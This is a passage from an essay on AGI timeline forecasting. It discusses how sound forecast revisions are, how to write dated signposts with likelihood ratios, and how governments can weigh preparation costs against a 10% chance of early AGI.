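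The reasons for a revision help to show whether it was sound. The 2026 revisions followed measurements by other people, which anyone could have named in advance as relevant. Some of the older ones look less sound. Lifland writes that he has forgotten why he moved from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, and thinks it was partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. He was right to correct the model's errors, but the correction is evidence about the model, not about AI. In the comments under the April 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, another forecaster described where his own dates stood, then corrected himself after rechecking his numbers and added that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

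Medians can also make small changes of mind look large. Walter's probability that AGI will have arrived rises by only ten percentage points between 2045 and 2055, so lowering it by five points moves his median about five years later. The probability of one fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2036, is a better measure of how much a forecast has changed.

There is a limit to how much a good forecaster should revise her probability for a fixed event. If her forecasts are sound, the squares of all her changes, including the last jump to 0 or 1, will on average add up to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is her starting probability. From 35%, that is 0.35 × 0.65 ≈ 0.23. A forecaster who moves up and down by 15 points twice a year for ten years reaches 20 × 0.15² = 0.45 before the final jump, about twice the average for sound forecasts. She can exceed the limit on one question by luck, but a person who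 exceeds it on many questions is reacting to noise. The table of medians doesn't allow this test. Judging only by the stated reasons, the 2026 revisions look mostly like responses to evidence, and those before 2025 are harder to defend.

### Writing signposts in advance

After an event, a forecaster can easily decide that she expected it all along. To prevent this, she can write signposts beforehand, each with an observation, a date and the change she will make in response.

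Greenblatt (2025) gives a good example of revising a forecast in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 185 in 2024, which he judged only somewhat faster. Because there had been reasonable arguments for a larger jump, its absence was also evidence.

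Forecasts without such intermediate steps are hard to learn from. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction but calls the lack of earlier milestones unfortunate. The post supplies them by working out what progress we would have to see before 2027 for the prediction to be likely to come true.

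A signpost also needs a measure that will still work on the date. Time horizons are a poor choice now, because Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities of the best models are getting harder to measure. The forecaster chooses three other observations, and writes down how likely each one is if AGI is coming by the end of 2036 and if it isn't:

| Observation | Deadline | Chance if AGI is coming | Chance if it isn't | Forecast after "yes" | Forecast after "no" |
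|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors report that AI chooses and runs most of the research at a leading AI company | end of 2027 | 30% | 10% | 62% | 30% |
| Governments or the leading companies begin an enforced halt to large training runs, lasting at least three years | end of 2028 | 4% | 13% | 14% | 37% |
| In six-month trials of ten office jobs whose results no computer can mark, AI learns as fast as new employees and does professional work in at least eight | end of 2029 | 60% | 15% | 68% | 20% |

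The chances in the middle columns are her judgements, and other people can substitute their own. For the research signpost, "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 30 ÷ 10 = 3, which raises her odds from 35:65 to 105:65, a probability of 62%. "No" has a ratio of 70 ÷ 90, which lowers her probability to 30%. The drop is small because AGI could easily arrive by 2036 without such a report in 2027. Someone who follows the November forecasts should lower their probability much further after a "no".

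The trials of office work would change her forecast most, because they test her two main remaining doubts, about learning on the job and about work that is hard to grade. If nobody runs such trials, their absence gives her no reason to change her forecast, and she looks for the nearest substitute.

Each row starts from 35% and doesn't account for the other rows. If several signposts come true, she can't simply multiply their ratios, because a company whose AI does its own research will probably also do better in the office trials. After each deadline she should reconsider the remaining chances and allow for the years that have passed.

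### Acting on a 10% chance

A decision rarely has to wait for the forecast to settle. Suppose that a ministry accepts a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. A step is worth taking if the chance of early arrival is greater than the cost of the step divided by what it would save in that case. With invented figures:

| Step | Cost | Saving if AGI comes by 2030 | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
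| Draft emergency rules for unemployment pay | $5 million | $500 million | 1% |
| Train reserve staff to handle claims | $40 million | $500 million | 8% |
| Halve the number of trainee accountants | $300 million | $600 million | 50% |

If the probability is 10%, the ministry should draft the rules and train the staff, but it should also keep training accountants. It would make the same choices at 9% or 45%, so arguing over the exact probability within that range would waste time. A better forecast matters only when it might cross a threshold at which the ministry would choose differently. If waiting would do little harm, the ministry can put off a borderline step until the next signpost is due.

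80,000 Hours compares the situation to an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode. Nobody would treat the experts' disagreement as a reason to board. The comparison is a good argument against doing nothing, but a passenger can easily take the next flight, so almost any real risk is reason enough not to board. Halting AI development would mean giving up far more, so it needs a much stronger case.

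### Unequal costs of acting early and late

Sarma and colleagues set out the argument for preparing early. If AI transforms the world in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, the results could include dangerous systems in use without safeguards and rushed, confused regulation. If the transformation takes until 2050, a government that started preparing in the 2020s will have built up technical staff and ways of testing AI earlier than it needed to, but these would still be useful.

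They also give the opposing case. Money spent on a speculative danger isn't available for present problems. Rules written too early may burden small companies more than large ones, discourage open-source work and delay defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. The damage from acting too late would be much more visible, which may make it seem larger.

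Which argument is stronger depends on the measure. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend starting with measures that depend little on when AGI arrives, such as hiring experts, testing AI systems, tracking their abilities and setting up forums where countries can talk. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if AGI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense mainly if it isn't. Officials who choose either should state when they assume AGI will arrive and when they will review that assumption.

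The time to act also depends on the problem:

- Security measures, which have to come before a system goes on sale, should assume the earlier of the plausible dates.
- Support for research and training should continue whatever the forecasts are, because stopping and restarting it is expensive.
- Help for workers can wait for actual job losses, but the system that delivers it takes years of legislation and administration, so governments have to build it first.

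Mowshowitz applies a similar test to anyone's plans. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027.

Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking plans that assume a long wait if AI completes several-week software projects on its own, or if more than half of AI research is automated. But they warn against committing in advance to a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that their designers expected to remain hard for years, and no single event of this kind changed policy much. People dispute what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. A forecaster can commit in advance to a new probability, because only her opinion is at stake, but a government would do better to commit to a review by a fixed date, with named people responsible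 for it.

### Can a small probability justify anything?

If the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny chance of preventing it seems to outweigh any cost. Sarma and colleagues concede that people could defend almost any amount of precautionary spending this way. Suppose an adviser wants $1 billion for a programme with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a loss of $10 quadrillion. Multiplying the chance by the loss gives an expected saving of $10 billion, so the programme appears to meet the ministry's rule.

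One reply is that 10% is not a tiny probability. People insure their houses against fire, which is much less likely than that in any year. Another adviser could claim that the $1 billion programme has a one-in-a-million chance of *causing* the same loss, perhaps by concentrating power in a few hands, and no evidence could show which adviser was right. When probabilities are that small and nobody can check them, they cancel out or depend on who is speaking. The 10% estimate for early AGI rests on surveys, trends and test results that people can examine and dispute.

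The case for acting also depends on how likely a policy is to work. Sarma and colleagues observe that officials who know an event has a 20% chance of happening still know little about whether a given policy would change it. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving early and a measure has a 2% chance of working when it does, the measure helps in only one case in 500. Its supporters have to argue for both estimates with equal care.

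The first few million dollars spent usually do more good than the next few million. A ministry with nobody who understands AI gains a lot from hiring 20 specialists, while one that already has 2,000 gains much less from hiring 20 more. Someone who thinks a 10% chance justifies hiring the first 20 can therefore oppose further hiring without contradiction.
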